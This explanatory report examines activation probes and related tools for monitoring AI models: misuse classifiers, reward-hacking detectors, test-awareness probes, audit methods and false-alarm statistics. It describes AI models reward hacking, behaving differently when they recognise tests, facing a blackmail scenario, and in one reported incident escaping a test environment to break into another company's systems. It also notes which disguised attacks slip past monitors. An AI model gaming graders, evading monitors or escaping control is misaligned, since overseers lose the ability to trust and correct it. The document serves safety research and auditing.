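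AuditBench did not include a trained lie probe among its internal tools. Such a probe might complement questioning, since an investigator could use prompts to form a suspicion, ask the model about it, and use the probe to check any denial. The FAR.AI results suggest that this would work well for a secret like the Bird Labs goal and poorly for one like the maths organism's, but an investigator would not know in advance which of these a real secret resembles.

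## Probes in deployed systems

The best-documented probes on deployed models are used to detect dangerous requests from users, not lies by the model. These probes are easier to test because experts can label a request by reading it, without knowing what the model believes. Developers have also used probes and related tools to study models' cheating and their awareness of being tested. Labels are harder to get for these studies, which also make stronger claims about what models know.

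### Google's misuse probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. Attackers' requests resemble those of defenders and ordinary programmers, so the team also tested the probes on harmless cybersecurity questions, such as how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. This tests claim 3 because it separates harmful requests from their usual topic.

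The main difficulty was prompt length. The team trained the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long, but prompts to Gemini can be a million tokens long. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. Fifty harmful tokens make up less than 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so they barely affect the average. Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens instead preserves the signal, but gives a long harmless prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to score highly by accident. One probe of this kind missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

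The probe the team chose for further experiments takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares it with the simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the requests.

| Error | Linear probe | Chosen probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags harmless cybersecurity questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
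| Flags harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Misses short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses attacks disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources. The new design handled long prompts but still missed many attacks that were disguised or spread over several turns. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

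### Pairing a probe with a second classifier

The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted language model. Kramár and colleagues combined the two, using the probe to classify the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the uncertain ones. When Flash handled about 8% of the prompts, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone. The error bars are wide, and the result depends on how the team weighted mistakes, with a false alarm on ordinary prompts counting ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

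Anthropic developed a similar system for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a linear probe screens every exchange, and suspicious ones go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate language model. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because a flag leads only to a closer check. In a trial on real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while an earlier system without probes had refused 0.38%. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and none found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

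Because both systems serve only as filters, neither depends on claims 4 or 5.

### Reward hacking and the word "know"

The interpretability company Goodfire makes a stronger claim in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). An AI agent is reward hacking when it gets a high score on a task without doing what the task's designers wanted, for example by exploiting a bug in the grading program. Goodfire counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. These included runs in which a model copied a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem itself.

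The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference of averages on simple synthetic code examples. They then searched for internet passages that scored highly along it. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use, and another was about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Goodfire also reports that its probes work well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when they monitor an agent's written reasoning.

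The detection results support claim 1. The passages are evidence for claim 3, since they share the idea of gaming a measure but look nothing like the training code. However, the passages describe cheating by other people and systems, so the direction responds to cheating as a topic. A high score during a run could mean that the model represents its own action as cheating, or only that the task contains related material, such as a visible grading program. It would help to compare runs where a model cheats with runs where it discusses the grader and then solves the task honestly.

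High-scoring passages and detection rates cannot establish claim 4 or claim 5. Goodfire puts "know" in quotation marks in the body of its post, though not in the title. A safer claim on this evidence is that the models' activations contain a signal related to cheating while the models cheat.

Even a reliable probe may add little if the cheating is obvious. The post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment with hacks that anyone could confirm from the output. Training mostly produced low-effort, visible hacks. Hidden hacks, which are where a probe would be most useful, almost never arose, so training had little chance to reinforce them.

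### Probes for test awareness

Developers test models to predict how the models will behave in use. These predictions can fail if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, so several groups have built probes to detect this recognition. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six data sets and 80 layers, and kept the best for each data set. They compared these probes with random directions and with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens.

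Those baselines leave out the prompt's format, which is another obvious clue. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. When a language model rewrote the user requests in benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. When given conversational test items, it classified none of them as tests.

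Devbunova then trained a probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. This reduced the errors on rewritten requests to 7.2%, and the probe recognised every conversational test item. She concludes that it had learned the difference between testing and use. But each kind of prompt came from its own source, and the prompts used to test the probe came from the same sources as those used to train it, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. Both probes also classified every prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as ordinary use.

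In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared probe scores with models' responses. They built probe directions for six open models from pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At the best layer, every model's probe separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of evaluation awareness, and the correlation between the probe's score and the awareness expressed in the response never exceeded 0.19. For four of the six models, random directions did at least as well.

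This could mean that the models recognise tests without saying so, or that the probes detect something else. Steering four of the models along the direction made them talk about evaluation more, but the direction came from prompts that mention an evaluator, so steering might introduce the topic without changing what a model represents about its situation. Noël's finding that such directions depend heavily on prompt wording is another reason for caution.

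### Text explanations in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a method that needs no labels to check the model for unspoken awareness of being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the method, which trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. An auditor can read the descriptions without deciding in advance what to look for.

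In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and has a secret that Claude could use to blackmail him. In one run, Claude chose not to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how often descriptions mentioned testing, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted Claude as aware of testing if the description for any of them referred to it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% for real conversations.

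Nobody can observe what Claude believed, so the researchers made three changes that should affect a belief about being tested:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of these Claude never mentioned a test. It flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations.
- They steered Claude towards or away from a direction for test awareness, and the measure rose or fell accordingly.
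- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The rewritten prompts are the best evidence, because the underlying task stayed the same. The comparison with real use is weaker because, as Devbunova pointed out, tests also differ from ordinary requests in format. Steering shows that the descriptions reflect a change the researchers made to the activations, but the descriptions might do this even if Claude held no belief about tests. The grading was also generous in places. One description counted as aware says only that a problem fits SWE-bench's format, which a model could recognise without concluding that anyone is testing it.

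The percentages are useful for comparing conditions, but not as estimates of how often Claude suspected a test. On the blackmail test, the percentage was lower than the share of transcripts in which Claude openly mentioned being tested, apparently because the 50 tokens often fell outside the relevant passage. The descriptions also contain false details, such as quotations that are not in the text.

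Another finding had stronger independent evidence. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, which they could check outside the model. They later found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

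Anthropic also suppressed the model's representations of test awareness. This modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, according to the model's system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Claude may therefore be more likely to assist misuse in real conversations than in tests. Alternatively, detecting whether a request is a test may be part of how Claude recognises misuse, in which case suppressing those representations would make it worse at recognising misuse in both settings.

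### When the behaviour is rare

Reward hacking was so common in Goodfire's runs that false alarms would hardly matter, but deception in ordinary use may be very rare. Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and flags 1% of honest ones. The table shows the expected results for a million replies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
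| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged replies, or 0.9%, are deceptive. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%. If half of all replies were deceptive, the probe's flags would be correct 99% of the time at its original false positive rate.

The probe is still useful for screening, because reviewers would find 95% of the deceptive replies by reading about 1% of all replies. A second classifier could reduce their work further. If it also caught 95% of deceptive replies and flagged 1% of honest ones, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, both would flag about 190 replies, of which 90 would be deceptive. In practice, the two would probably make some of the same mistakes. Blocking replies or accusing a model based on the probe's flag alone would be wrong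 more than 99% of the time.

### Setting a threshold and keeping it

The calculation assumes that the false positive rate stays at 1%, which is hard to guarantee. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes on a small AI agent that had just read a tool's output containing malicious instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting whether the agent would follow the instructions, but with its threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, it detected none of the 38 cases where the agent did. Two other probes, with thresholds set for 10%, had actual false positive rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

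False alarms also accumulate when a probe checks the same task repeatedly. With a 5% rate per check, ten independent checks would raise at least one false alarm on 40% of harmless tasks. Gao gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases, n, needed to set a threshold whose false positive rate is at most f with 95% confidence:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

This is 59 cases for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%.

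An update to the model can then make the threshold wrong. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set the thresholds to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then kept the probes and thresholds while replacing the models with updated versions. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 151,000 false alarms in the example above. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same, but it pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold.

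Shire and Kim could restore the false positive rate in the nine comparisons of their first phase by resetting the probe's threshold on stored harmless prompts. Checking how many harmful prompts the probe still catches requires labelled harmful prompts.

### Missed cases and verdicts on a whole model

Deployment provides plenty of evidence about a probe's false alarms, because people can review what it flags, but little about the cases it misses. In the example, only about 1 in 198,000 unflagged replies is deceptive, so reviewing a few thousand at random would probably find none. Reviewers may also be unable to recognise successful deception from the text. Retraining the probe on confirmed flags does not solve the problem, because those are the kinds of deception it already catches.

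The 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's weapons classifier has the same limitation. It shows that the system rarely interferes with users, but a system that missed every attack would have an even lower rate. Measuring misses requires people who attack the system deliberately and know what they asked for. The nearest equivalent for deception is to test probes on model organisms, which are models trained to hide a known secret, and the results vary widely between secrets.

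Monitoring only requires a developer to decide which replies deserve a closer look, while certifying that a model is honest requires an auditor to make a claim about all the situations the model will meet, including ones nobody has tried. Counting flags does not support such a claim. Under the assumptions above, a completely honest model would produce about 10,000 flags per million replies, compared with 10,094 for the model that deceives 100 times. Chance alone would typically shift the count by about 100, and an error of 0.01 percentage points in the estimated false positive rate would shift it by another 100.

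Carefully reviewing a random sample would give a clearer answer, but the sample has to be large. By the formula above, an auditor would need to find no deception in about 30,000 replies to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. This assumes that reviewers recognise every deceptive reply and that the model behaves the same way outside the sample. A model that deceives only in unusual, high-stakes situations could easily pass this review.

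### Outside auditors' access to activations

Outside auditors can rarely use probes on the leading companies' models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals as highly limited, and says that access in general depends on developers' discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators can often only send the model questions and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. It proposes three levels of access. Only the highest level includes full access to internals, and it might suit models whose capabilities have jumped suddenly.

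Outside investigators may get little access even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers did the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's reporting requirement did not apply because it covers only narrowly defined critical incidents.

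In the influential paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that an auditor who sees only a model's outputs cannot cover the enormous number of possible inputs, and that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers without fixing the underlying problem. Access to internals lets auditors run stronger attacks, study the mechanisms behind a behaviour, and train the model further to reveal dormant capabilities.

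This case rests mainly on what the techniques make possible. Goyal and colleagues have since measured a gain in lie detection from access to one hidden layer, but mostly for lies the model was instructed to tell. On FAR.AI's planted secrets, the model's answer probabilities worked about as well as the largest probe. The evidence supports giving auditors at least those probabilities and one layer of activations, but it does not show that full access would let them reliably detect deception.

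Companies object that giving auditors access could expose trade secrets and private data. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses on a developer's systems without being able to copy the model. That access would be enough to train a probe. Auditors would also need a sample of ordinary traffic to measure the probe's false positive rate, and confirmed cases of deception to measure how often it misses deception.
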